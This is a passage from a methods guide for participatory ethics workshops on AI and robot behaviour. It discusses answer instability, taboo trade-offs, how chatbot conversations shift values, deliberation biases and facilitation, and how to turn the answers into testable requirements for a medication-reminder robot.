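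People took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason. In one case, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual one. People changed their answers most when the two patients were about equal according to the respondents' own apparent priorities.

Mitic and colleagues found something similar in their survey of conflicts between AI values. They showed participants each conflict twice in one sitting, with the order reversed, and participants chose the same action 79% of the time. Participants spent 9 seconds longer on the conflicts where they switched. In both studies, many switches seem to come from people finding the choice close rather than from inattention.

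An organiser who asks for a private answer before and after a discussion should therefore expect some changes that the discussion didn't cause. If the heart-tablet case were a close call for all 20 participants, about five might give a different second answer even without the discussion. The real number is probably lower, because one story is easier to remember for two hours than one kidney choice among 60.

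To estimate how many people would change their answers without discussion, the organiser can add a second scenario that no team discusses and count how many people change their answers to it. The direction of the changes also matters. If four people switch to silence and four switch to a reminder, they may just be undecided, but eight switches in the same direction are harder to explain by chance. Asking people how close the choice felt would help to identify the undecided.

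Instability also matters to anyone who trains software on people's choices. Boerstler and colleagues built a separate model from each session and compared its predictions with those of models from the same person's other sessions. In the second study, the predictions from one kind of model matched in 80% of cases on average, compared with 89% for an imaginary person who follows fixed rules perfectly. Imperfections in the models therefore explain about half of the disagreement, but the rest suggests that people changed how they decided.

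### When people refuse to weigh two values

Some participants will object to the choice itself. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important and forbids trading for ordinary goods. Exchanging a sacred value for money is a taboo trade-off, while choosing between two sacred values, such as two people's lives, is a tragic trade-off.

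They had 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the tragic version, he has one liver for two equally sick boys. In the taboo version, he can pay for a transplant for five-year-old Johnny or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. Participants also read whether Robert decided quickly or after much thought, and what he chose. Their answers produced an outrage score from 1 to 7:

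| Choice | Robert decided quickly | Robert thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Money against a life | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One life against another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People respected Robert for thinking for a long time when he had to choose between the two boys, but condemned him for it when the choice involved money. In the money case, even when he saved Johnny, the outrage score was 3.43 if he had hesitated and 1.51 if he hadn't.

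Workshop participants have to think carefully about a trade-off, as Robert did. If the trade-off is between a user's control over her own life and her health, they will probably see this as appropriate. If it is between her dignity and the care company's staff costs, some may resent the question and think less of a teammate who tries to answer it. The organiser should check each scenario for this risk before the session.

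People can answer immediately without being careless. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that treating a value as absolute can make a decision easier, because there is nothing to weigh. In their two experiments, how difficult people found a choice followed a different pattern from how upsetting they found it.

Whether people refuse a trade-off can also depend on how it is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Suppose a participant won't let the robot report refusals just to save the company money. The facilitator replies that the savings would pay for visits to other patients, and the participant agrees. The participant has learned something relevant if the company really would spend the money on visits, but if nobody knows where the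 money would go, the facilitator has talked them out of an objection. It seems best to ask only once whether any condition would change a refusal.

### Shifts after talking to a language model

Being interviewed by a chatbot may itself change people's priorities. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 US adults. In each of three rounds, participants read about someone's real dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current city.

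In the second round, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people reason without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions.

After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones. They shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale compared with people who only read, with similar results for all three chatbots. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, a group of values that includes achievement and power. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

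The shift was moderate, and the experiment doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision, because the researchers didn't score which side the advice took. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time with the dilemma may have contributed to the shift. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted, so an organiser couldn't rule out an effect by asking whether the chatbot seemed good or trustworthy.

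A chatbot that tries to persuade people may have a longer-lasting effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

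Among the 47 people who returned, ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose and stayed higher. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot was arguing in that same direction. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation, but a chatbot that argued in a random direction would have been a cleaner test.

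An organiser who uses a chatbot should collect a private answer before the conversation and another at least a day later, as well as one straight after it. If only the answer straight after the conversation differs, it probably shouldn't be built into a robot.

### Same values, different predictions

Two people may disagree about the reminder because they have different priorities or expect different outcomes. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) call mixing these two kinds of judgement "normative-empirical conflation". In their example, Alice wants a chatbot to give whatever answer is most likely to keep a user in a health crisis alive. She has no medical training, so she may choose the wrong answer, and her choice would misrepresent what she wants.

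They express a person's support for an action roughly like this:

*Support ≈ the sum, over all objectives, of importance × expected change in the chance of achieving the objective*

Suppose three people consider reminding the user again after she has refused. Each has two objectives, that she avoids a health crisis and that she feels in control. All three expect the reminder to lower the chance that she feels in control by 50 percentage points. The numbers are invented:

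| Person | Importance of health | Importance of control | Expected change in chance of avoiding a crisis | Support for the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 1 | +20 points | 3 × 0.20 − 1 × 0.50 = +0.10 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | +2 points | 3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.50 = −0.44 |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | +20 points | 1 × 0.20 − 3 × 0.50 = −1.30 |

A count of votes would put Ben and Cleo together because both vote for silence, but Ben shares Ada's values. If a pharmacist convinced Ben that the reminder matters as much as Ada thinks, he would change his vote. Cleo already believes it matters that much and still wants silence.

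Konya and colleagues separate the two kinds of judgement by giving them to different people. They tried this for chatbot conversations about mental health, with about 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts:

1. About 300 members of the public proposed good and bad outcomes, and values that should limit how the chatbot pursues them.
2. A language model turned the proposals with broad support into objectives, and the experts revised the wording.
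3. Another 300 or so people voted on the objectives. The researchers kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group.
4. The experts wrote rules for the chatbot's behaviour and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.

Between 96% and 98% of participants supported each final set of objectives. An earlier project that asked the public about a policy for chatbot behaviour had reached 76% support, and the researchers suspect that separating values from predictions explains the increase. That may be partly right, but the objectives are also easy to support. For example, one was that the user should come to understand the issue better, which people can support without giving anything up.

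Objectives can conflict again in the fourth step, where a rule's score is its average effect on all the objectives. Each objective counts equally, although the public had ranked them by preference, so a rule that helps two minor objectives and hurts an important one could still score well. Konya and colleagues say future work should deal with conflicting wishes. For the medication robot, a pharmacist could estimate the effect of a missed dose, but lay people should still say how much risk they would accept for the sake of control.

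Another approach is to state the consequences in the scenario, as the citizens' juries did by specifying each system's accuracy. But participants may not believe what they read. One juror doubted that AI could recognise something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. If someone voted on the basis of that doubt, their vote would look like a preference for explanations even if it came from disbelief in the accuracy figures.

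Giving participants agreed facts may not resolve many of their disagreements either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed hundreds of expert conversations about the risks of AI and found that opponents disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. In the debate over AI companions, they also disagreed about definitions and values. Lay people may differ from experts, but they also have to predict how a user will react to a robot.

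A prototype chatbot in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) argues from values opposed to the user's and tries to identify whether the two disagree about causes or priorities. A facilitator can try to do the same by asking "What do you think will happen if the robot stays silent?" and then "If you turned out to be wrong about that, would you change your answer?" Ben would say yes to the second question and Cleo would say no.

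### Preparing the conflict

Principle cards help people put their values into words, but they also suggest values to them. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which interventions, including some that primed particular values, shifted people's reported priorities by small to medium amounts. Those experiments didn't test workshop cards, but cards could have a similar effect because they also name values. Arzberger and colleagues avoided this influence in their diary-based workshops by not giving participants a list of values.

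Without a list of values, people may forget some that matter to them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, and none asked for self-respect, forgiveness or a sense of belonging. People may still mind losing their self-respect, for example when a robot scolds them in front of visitors, but they probably don't think of it when the question is about AI in general.

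The organiser can do both by having each person write down what matters in the case before seeing any cards. Teams then receive the cards, including blank ones. The organiser should record which principles people mentioned without help.

The first scenario should involve only two principles, mainly so that the organiser can interpret the answer. People can handle more than two. In the kidney study, one pair of patients differed in five ways, and participants gave their usual answer 99% of the time because the choice was clear to them. But if two actions differ on health, obedience, privacy and fairness, a vote for silence doesn't show which principle decided it. It's better to add principles one at a time. For example, the user could be alone in the first version and have a visitor in the second, and anyone who changes their answer can say whether privacy was the reason.

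Invented cases let everyone answer the same question, with both sides equally strong. Lived cases are richer, as the diary study showed, but the person telling the story knows how it ended. Rahman and colleagues compromised by starting from real requests for advice on Reddit, keeping those with good reasons on both sides, and removing identifying details. For the medication workshop, pharmacists and users could supply true stories of refused tablets, and the organiser would remove the names and endings.

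Participants also need a way to reject both actions, and "neither" can mean several things. The answer sheet could offer:

- The robot should stay silent.
- The robot should remind her again.
- It depends on: ______
- Both seem equally good or equally bad to me.
- Nobody should weigh these things against each other.
- The robot should do something else: ______

Anyone who chooses one of the last four can then say which of the two actions they would prefer if the robot had no other options, or decline to answer. This keeps the answers comparable without counting a refusal as a vote. Without the blanks, people could easily avoid the question by answering "it depends."

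### A balanced and a loaded wording

A balanced version of the medication case might read:

> Mrs Hill is 74 and lives alone. She takes a heart tablet every morning. Today she says she doesn't want it and tells the robot not to remind her. Her doctor has said that missing one dose is unlikely to harm her, but missing several in a row could. At nine o'clock the pill box is still closed.
>
> A. The robot stays silent. It does as she asked, but she may miss a tablet she would have taken after a reminder.
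>
> B. The robot reminds her once more. She may take the tablet, but the robot has gone against what she asked.

The two options are about the same length, and each includes a benefit and a drawback. Mitic and colleagues also stated a drawback or risk for each action in their resignation-letter scenario. The doctor's statement here is invented, and a real workshop would need one from a clinician who knows the medicine.

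A loaded version might read:

> Mrs Hill, a frail widow of 74, needs her heart tablets to stay alive. This morning she is confused and stubbornly refuses to take one. Should the robot ignore the danger, or protect her with a gentle reminder?

"Stubbornly" and "gentle" only push the reader towards one side, but "confused" changes the case by suggesting that Mrs Hill may not be able to decide for herself. "To stay alive" changes the consequences by implying that a single missed tablet could kill her. The scenario also gives no drawback to the reminder and no benefit to silence.

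Asking whether the robot should "respect a grown woman's decision or keep nagging her in her own home" can just as easily push people the other way. Organisers may not notice a slant that matches their own view. Before the session, they should show the text to one person who prefers silence and one who prefers a reminder, and ask each whether it includes their best reason. Half the participants should see option B first.

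With several hundred people, a survey can measure how much the wording matters. The organiser would randomly give each participant the balanced version or one of the two loaded ones. Suppose 60% choose silence after the balanced text, 55% after the text that favours the reminder and 64% after the text that favours silence. Most people's views would then seem not to depend much on the wording. If the three figures were 60%, 25% and 85%, an organiser who reports that 60% of people want silence should also report how easily the wording changed the answer.

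## Preventing bias during the discussion

A discussion can be biased even if the account of Mrs Hill's refused heart tablet is balanced. Suppose a care worker opens by saying that anyone who has seen a stroke would want the reminder. Teammates who preferred no reminder may change their minds because they have learned something, or they may go along because the care worker sounds like an expert or because arguing feels rude.

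Discussion ought to change some minds, so a changed answer isn't in itself a sign of bias. The organiser has to work out whether people moved because of the reasons they heard or because of who gave them. Five kinds of bias can cause trouble:

| Bias | How it works | Warning sign | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination by high-status members | People defer to a job, an education or a confident manner | An expert speaks first and others repeat the point | Everyone writes an answer before anyone speaks |
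| Convergence within the team | Members avoid disagreeing, or want to finish | Fast agreement with few reasons | Private answers afterwards, and a record of dissent |
| Movement towards an extreme | People mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour | Everyone grows more certain of the answer most of them began with | A request for the strongest opposing case |
| Neglect of what only one member knows | Only one person can raise the fact, and nobody else can confirm it | Written notes contain points the team never discussed | Asking each person for something the others may not know |
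| Steering by the facilitator | Questions and summaries hint at a preferred answer | People look to the facilitator for approval | Neutral prompts, and a record in members' own words |

### The evidence from 21 deliberative polls

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for the first three biases in 21 deliberative polls held between 1994 and 2009, mostly in the United States and Britain. The polls covered topics from crime to electricity supply and used confidential questionnaires. The researchers analysed 2,601 group-issue pairs, each consisting of one group's answers on one issue.

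They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated three numbers for each pair:

*Homogenisation = s₁ − s₂*

*Polarisation = (M₂ − M₁) × S*

*Domination = (M₂ − M₁) × R*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the group's opinions, which measures how widely they are spread, and *M* is their average. The subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the discussion. *S* is +1 if the average started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below, so polarisation is positive when the average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. *R* is +1 if the group's socially advantaged members started above the average and −1 if they started below it, so domination is positive when the average moves towards their initial view.

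| Measure | Share of pairs in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | +0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | +0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |
| Domination by men with both advantages | 46.6% | −0.015 |

Only homogenisation happened in more than half the pairs, and it was weak. In a group of 20 with a typical spread of opinion, two people each moving 0.1 towards the average would reduce the standard deviation by about 0.015, more than the average effect. Groups also moved slightly towards the middle of the scale more often than towards an extreme.

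Although the effects were small, people did change their opinions, with the average participant moving by 0.2, a fifth of the scale. Men and women moved towards each other by similar amounts, and better-educated members moved further towards the less educated than the less educated moved towards them.

(The paper's text gives 372 groups and 139 issues, but its table of polls adds up to 397 and 134. The table seems to be right, because multiplying each poll's groups by its issues gives exactly 2,601 pairs in total.)

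Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants mostly weighed the arguments instead of giving in to social pressure. The results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. If people had changed their answers at random, groups would also have moved towards the men's view about half the time. The average could also be near zero if some groups gave in to their advantaged members and about as many others moved the opposite way. The study measured deference to broad social categories, so a talkative retired teacher with a modest income could have swayed a group without affecting the figures. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, developed deliberative polling, so independent tests would be welcome.

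The bigger problem for an EETAS workshop is that it lacks protections the polls had. The researchers single out three: the polls never asked groups for a joint decision, they firmly discouraged votes and public statements of a final opinion during the discussion, and they recruited a random sample of people and assigned them to groups at random. An EETAS team has to name a preferred behaviour and can earn the optional points by agreeing. The polls' groups were also much larger, averaging about 15 people, and heard from panels of experts between discussions. The study is good evidence that discussion doesn't have to produce these biases, but it doesn't show that a team of five filling in a form will avoid them.

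### Speaking time, respect and influence

Other studies of the conversations themselves seem to have conflicting findings. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) analysed five US deliberative polls with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women didn't differ significantly in speaking time, word count or number of statements. In a poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes and white participants for 13.

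Gerber (2014), in *Equal Partners in Dialogue?*, found that women spoke for 48.5% less time than comparable men in 13 groups discussing immigration at Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll in Brussels. The gap shrank considerably when the 11 people who never spoke were excluded, but it remained significant.

More recently, researchers analysed transcripts from Shaping Our Future, an online poll of 664 young Americans in May 2021. Men spoke 34% longer than comparable women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants and those with more education also spoke longer. On the first day, about one participant in ten said nothing, and people with less education were especially likely to be silent.

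The settings may explain part of the difference. Four of Siu's five polls were voice-only, and a human moderator could mute speakers and rearrange the queue. Europolis participants met face to face in groups of 11 to 16, with interpreters. But Shaping Our Future also had a button for requesting a turn, and software moderated, so a queue evidently isn't enough. Shaping Our Future's participants were also younger and mostly students, and no study has varied these features one at a time.

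The studies also measured different things. Gerber distinguishes contribution, how much a person speaks, from consideration, the number of other members who respond civilly to that person's points at least once. Working-class participants received 39% less consideration than others, although their total speaking time wasn't significantly lower. They tended to speak less often, and people who spoke more often generally got more responses, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of contempt. Women spoke much less than men but didn't receive clearly less consideration overall, except in the groups with the widest mix of nationalities.

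In Siu's polls, people who talked more didn't pull others towards their views. Groups moved towards the men's starting opinion 51.5% of the time and towards the better-educated members' opinion 54.2% of the time. In Shaping Our Future, groups moved towards the men's view in 55% of 448 cases, even though men had spoken far longer. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce if the cases were independent, but they weren't, because each group supplied several.

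| | Did advantaged members speak longer? | Did others respond to them more? | Did opinions move towards them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu, five US polls | Not consistently | Not measured | About half the time |
| Gerber, Europolis | Men did | Yes, by social class; no clear overall gap by gender | Not measured |
| Shaping Our Future | Yes | Not measured | 48% to 58% of the time, depending on the advantage |

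Siu's polls appear to be among the 21 that Luskin and colleagues analysed, so the two results on influence don't independently confirm each other. Still, unequal speaking time often seems to have little effect on people's private opinions in a well-run poll. This offers little reassurance about workshops, where whatever people don't say aloud is lost.

### Managers, experts and quick agreement

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong in more than 70 ethics workshops at Google between 2019 and 2025. The roughly 1,000 participants were not lay stakeholders but practitioners from product and research teams that had volunteered.

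The researchers identified 24 types of failure from facilitators' notes, interviews and observation. They link these to epistemic trust, meaning whether participants find the workshop and its facilitators credible enough to take seriously. Many are specific to companies, such as postponing ethics until after a product launch, but those involving rank and agreement seem more likely to occur in a lay workshop too.

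In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and used ethical considerations to justify decisions already made, while junior members stayed largely silent. The manager also posted opinions in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be thinking alone. In the next exercise, the facilitators had people write their answers before speaking, invited junior members by name to speak, and stepped in when the manager began to speak for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were challenging the manager's earlier points.

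Among lay people, the equivalent might be a daughter who answers every question for her mother, or a care worker whom everyone treats as the authority on heart tablets. The care worker may well know more about missed doses, but that is no reason to defer to them about how much nagging a person should have to put up with.

Teams that got on well sometimes had shallower discussions, because disagreeing was socially risky. Lange and colleagues suggest inviting dissent explicitly or assigning someone to argue the other side. They also warn that calling on quiet people can produce reluctant, minimal answers. This is consistent with the story of the manager, because people in that workshop had already written something down, and reading out a note is easier than inventing an opinion in front of seven people.

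The researchers rightly call their conclusions practitioner hypotheses. They didn't measure outcomes or compare workshops with and without these remedies, and the people who ran the workshops also helped judge them.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) reports similar observations from eleven pilot training sessions for professionals, policymakers and students. Beginners tended to reach quick, polarised conclusions and sometimes followed a more experienced member. The paper suggests asking participants what would change their judgement, or whether the same reasoning would hold in other circumstances. The evidence is again informal, and unlike lay stakeholders, who come to contribute, these participants had come to learn.

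### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose the woman on the team who receives care knows that her heart tablets make her dizzy, so she skips them on days when she takes the bus. This could change the discussion, because a refusal that looks like forgetfulness or stubbornness might be a sensible precaution. But the team is less likely to hear this than to hear what everyone already knows, that missing tablets can be dangerous.

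Simple arithmetic explains part of the problem. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, then in a team of five:

*Known to all five: 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%*

*Known to one: 1 − 0.7¹ = 30%*

The 30% is invented, and real people don't decide independently what to mention, but the disadvantage exists at any figure between 0% and 100%. Even after someone mentions a fact that only they know, the group may ignore it because nobody else can confirm it. If nobody responds, the person who raised it may conclude that it doesn't matter.

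Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can find the best option only by combining facts that different members hold. Groups tend to spend too much time discussing what every member already knew. Unlike those tasks, the question about the robot has no correct answer, but a team discussing it can still fail to pool what its members know.

The organiser can therefore ask everyone to write down one thing from their own life that the others may not know. The facilitator lists these points where everyone can see them and returns to any that the team hasn't discussed. Some will be too private to share, so people need to be able to mark a note "for the organiser only".

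### What facilitation changes

A small comparison in the German city of Magdeburg suggests that facilitation can improve a discussion without making people speak equal amounts. Seventeen residents, in three groups, had up to three hours to propose ways of making the city centre better for pedestrians. One group ran its own discussion. In another, a professional facilitator alternated between individual tasks, small groups and discussion by the whole group. In the third, participants spoke one at a time to a facilitator, who kept others from interrupting and wrote their points on four flip charts.

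| | No facilitator | Varied activities | Speaking in turn to the facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Time used | 1 hour 45 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Ease of contributing ideas | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| How different the perspectives were | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The last three rows are average ratings, apparently out of 5. In the group without a facilitator, one man proposed a procedure, took charge and did 31% of the talking, when an equal share would have been 20%. The others made a woman the note-taker, and the same man said that women mostly have better handwriting.

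But speaking time was distributed similarly in all three groups, and the two quietest people in each were women. The facilitator who took people in turn let them talk for as long as they liked. This protects hesitant speakers but doesn't stop fluent ones from talking longer, so an organiser who wants roughly equal speaking time has to limit each turn.

The same format produced the fewest interruptions and by far the highest rating for differing perspectives, so it may help draw out what only one person knows. But participants also found it the hardest format to contribute in. Only one group used each format, so any of these differences could come from the people rather than the format.

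*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a larger trial by the British think tank Demos to find out whether online groups could manage without a facilitator in each one. Forty-one residents of the London borough of Camden discussed adult social care over three sessions. A trained facilitator led some parts of the discussion, and participants ran other parts themselves while software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken.

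Across the sessions, 83% to 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views during the self-run parts, though some may not have used them. Groups improved with practice but still had long silences, and one participant noticed two others who "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several people found discussions of 10 to 15 minutes too long, which Demos says is a rare complaint when there is a facilitator. These are staff reflections, not a controlled comparison.

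Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that 30 of the 41 participants returned for the final stage, where the panel's statements of what it expected from the care system received between 83% and 97% support. Those figures would be weaker evidence of agreement if quiet or unconvinced participants were more likely to drop out. Organisers who hold several sessions should compare the first private answers of participants who return with the answers of those who drop out.

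A facilitator can also introduce bias. Lange and colleagues found that expert facilitators sometimes silenced participants because the experts' views seemed to carry special weight. They therefore trained the facilitators to ask questions instead of making claims. Prégent and Grinbaum advise against steering a group towards one interpretation early on and want facilitators to be comfortable leaving people in disagreement.

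Facilitators can steer a discussion even when they mean well. When someone raised a concern in the third Magdeburg group, the facilitator often asked whether they had a solution. This question works well for concerns about pedestrian crossings. But a participant who thinks the robot should never report a refusal may have no solution to offer, and the question implies that an objection is incomplete without one. Asking "What worries you most about that?" would keep the discussion on the objection.

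Facilitators should use the same written prompts at every table and read each summary back to the team before writing it down. With four teams, the organiser could have two facilitators swap tables halfway through. If a team's reasons change abruptly after the swap, the organiser should check the recording for hints from either facilitator.

### A running order for one scenario

The following sequence takes 30 minutes, so a two-hour workshop can include it only once, preferably with the heart-tablet scenario that all teams discuss. It combines the confidential questionnaires used in deliberative polls with remedies that facilitators say have helped, but nobody has tested the full sequence.

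1. **Write alone (3 minutes).** Each person rates the options from 0, "certainly stay silent", to 10, "certainly remind her", gives a reason, and adds one thing the others may not know. Nobody posts anything in a chat or shows their sheet.
2. **Go round the table (5 minutes).** Everyone has one minute without interruption to share a reason or an experience, but not their rating. People may read from their notes or pass and come back later. Anyone with professional authority on the subject goes last.
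3. **Discuss (10 minutes).** The facilitator steps in if one person speaks for another, and returns to points on the list that nobody has taken up.
4. **Make the strongest opposing case (5 minutes).** The facilitator asks the team to make the best case against the answer it seems to favour. Everyone contributes, so no single person has to play the awkward one. Then each person says what would change their mind.
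5. **Write alone again (3 minutes).** Each person gives a new rating and, if it has changed, names the fact or argument that changed it.
6. **Complete the team's record (4 minutes).** The team notes its preferred behaviour, any constraint and who disagrees.

Participants write their second private answer before the team makes its joint record, because some would want their own answer to match one the team had already announced. The opening round excludes ratings, following the deliberative polls, where participants could say what a policy would do and whether that was good without declaring a side.

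In Step 4, if the team is evenly split, the facilitator can ask each side to state the other's case until the other side accepts the description. A team may have only seven minutes for each remaining scenario, so the parts most worth keeping are probably a minute of silent writing at the start and another at the end.

### Logging a team of five

An observer can check for signs of bias with a watch and a sheet of paper. Every 15 seconds, they mark the name of whoever is speaking, which gives 120 marks in a 30-minute discussion. They also note how many of the other four members respond to each person's points at least once, a simple version of Gerber's measure. The organiser adds the private ratings later.

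The log below is invented. It covers 30 minutes of talk in Team 1 of the seating plan, where three people began in favour of silence and two in favour of a reminder:

| Member | Marks | Speaking share | Members who responded | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | 50 | 42% | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Relative | 30 | 25% | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Member of the public | 22 | 18% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
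| Manages own tablets | 11 | 9% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Receives care at home | 7 | 6% | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The average rises from 5.6 to 7.2, and the standard deviation falls from 2.4 to 1.2. If the organiser decided beforehand to treat the care worker as the high-status member, the three measures on this 0-to-10 scale are:

*Homogenisation = 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2*

*Polarisation = (7.2 − 5.6) × 1 = 1.6*

*Domination = (7.2 − 5.6) × 1 = 1.6*

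The combination of these numbers should worry the organiser. All three people who preferred silence switched sides, everyone who moved went towards the most talkative member's view, and nobody responded to the one person who receives care. None of the numbers is alarming alone, because someone has to speak most, and a discussion that never brought people closer would be odd. The care worker's 42% might also include answers to questions that the others asked.

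Indecision probably doesn't explain why all three switched. In the kidney study, people who faced the same close choice twice changed their answer about a quarter of the time. If these three were equally undecided and changed independently, the chance that all of them would switch is about 0.24³, or 1.4%. So the discussion probably changed their minds, but we can't tell from the log whether it did so fairly.

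Participants' written reasons are the best guide to why they changed their ratings. "I didn't know that several missed doses in a row could be so dangerous" suggests learning, provided that the claim is correct. "She knows more about it than I do" suggests deference, as does a new rating with no reason. If other teams also moved towards a reminder, with different people doing most of the talking, the change is more likely to be due to the argument than to one persuasive speaker.

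If the doubt remains, the organiser should keep both sets of private answers beside the team's record and phone the three people a few days later. The organiser should begin each call with an open question about what the robot should do, before mentioning the team's decision. The organiser should also give the woman who receives care a chance to explain anything she wrote on her sheet that nobody discussed.

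## Turning answers into requirements for the AI system

After the workshop on Mrs Hill's heart tablet, the developers receive a record sheet from each of the four teams and two private answers from each of the 20 participants. They can't build a robot directly from these. If a sheet reads "only remind her if it really matters", an engineer has to decide what matters, and may not notice that this is an ethical decision. Participants can also lose influence later, when somebody counts the answers or the company chooses which results to act on.

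### What to record

The EETAS record sheet covers one team. To combine the teams, the organiser needs one record per scenario that keeps people's private answers separate from their team's decision. The entries below are invented:

| What to record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Mrs Hill refuses today's reminder (balanced wording; half the participants saw each option first) |
| Preferred behaviour | Silence: 12 people before the discussion, 11 after. Reminder: 8 before, 9 after |
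| Reasons, in people's own words | "I know which ones I can skip"; "My mother stopped hers for three days and had a stroke" |
| Constraint | One further reminder if the doctor has marked the tablet as unsafe to miss. Three of four teams named this, and 15 of 20 people accepted it in private |
| Dissent | Five people would accept no further reminder. Three of them receive care at home |
| Still unknown | Whether the robot can tell when a visitor is present |

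Fifteen of the 20 participants support the constraint, but that may not be enough to go ahead, because three of the four who receive care at home reject it.

How the developers can respond depends on the dissenters' reasons. If the three object to a robot that overrides them without having asked, the developers can have each user agree to the extra reminder during setup. That won't help if they think nobody should be nagged at home, even with prior consent. A bare list of rules, such as the one Bergman and colleagues drew from focus groups, leaves out these reasons.

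### From the record to a requirement

Suppose the dissenters' objection was about consent. The developers could then write:

> 1. When the user refuses a reminder, the robot shall not mention that dose again, except under rule 2.
> 2. If the pill box is still closed 30 minutes after the refusal, the robot shall remind the user once more, provided that the doctor has marked the medicine as unsafe to miss, the user agreed to follow-up reminders during setup, and nobody else is in the room.
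> 3. If the robot cannot tell whether a condition in rule 2 holds, it shall treat the condition as unmet.

Engineers can test these rules by setting up each situation and watching what the robot does:

| Unsafe to miss? | User agreed? | Alone? | Pill box after 30 minutes | Robot should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Closed | Remind once, then stay silent |
| No | Yes | Yes | Closed | Stay silent |
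| Yes | No | Yes | Closed | Stay silent |
| Yes | Yes | No | Closed | Stay silent |
| Yes | Yes | Unclear | Closed | Stay silent |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Stay silent |

The developers, not the participants, came up with the 30 minutes and all of rule 3. Silence makes sense when the robot can't tell whether a visitor is there, but it could be dangerous if the doctor just hasn't marked a new prescription yet. The developers also need to decide how often the robot may mistakenly mention the tablet in front of a visitor. They should ask a pharmacist about the medical risks and take the rest back to the participants, if only by phone.

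Another gap concerns Mrs Hill's conflicting instructions. In the spring she agreed to follow-up reminders, but today she refuses one. OpenAI addresses a similar conflict in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October 2026 version covers a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first. If the user asks for it despite the earlier instruction, the model should order it.

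On that approach, Mrs Hill could cancel her second reminder by saying "I know I agreed to this, but not today". thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, and someone whose memory is failing might agree. How binding an earlier agreement should be is a good question for a follow-up session, because the original scenario didn't mention one.

Participants wanted the condition about visitors for privacy, but it also requires the robot to watch for visitors, who haven't agreed to anything. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) proposes a format for requirements that involve monitoring people. Each requirement states when it applies, what the system "shall" do and which stakeholders it concerns. It then pairs each stakeholder with a value, such as freedom, and a one-sentence reason for choosing that value. Listing the visitor as a stakeholder would at least make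 the developers consider what a visitor might object to.

The software then estimates where stakeholders may disagree. It uses an existing map of 56 human values, on which opposing values lie far apart, and turns the distance between two people's values into a score from 0 to 1. In a factory that tracks its workers' location, for example, a worker who chose freedom and a manager who chose authority score 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores.

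Pfister and colleagues intend the score to show which conflicts people should discuss first, not to settle them. The score can miss conflicts, because two people who both chose privacy would score 0 even if one meant secrecy and the other meant control.

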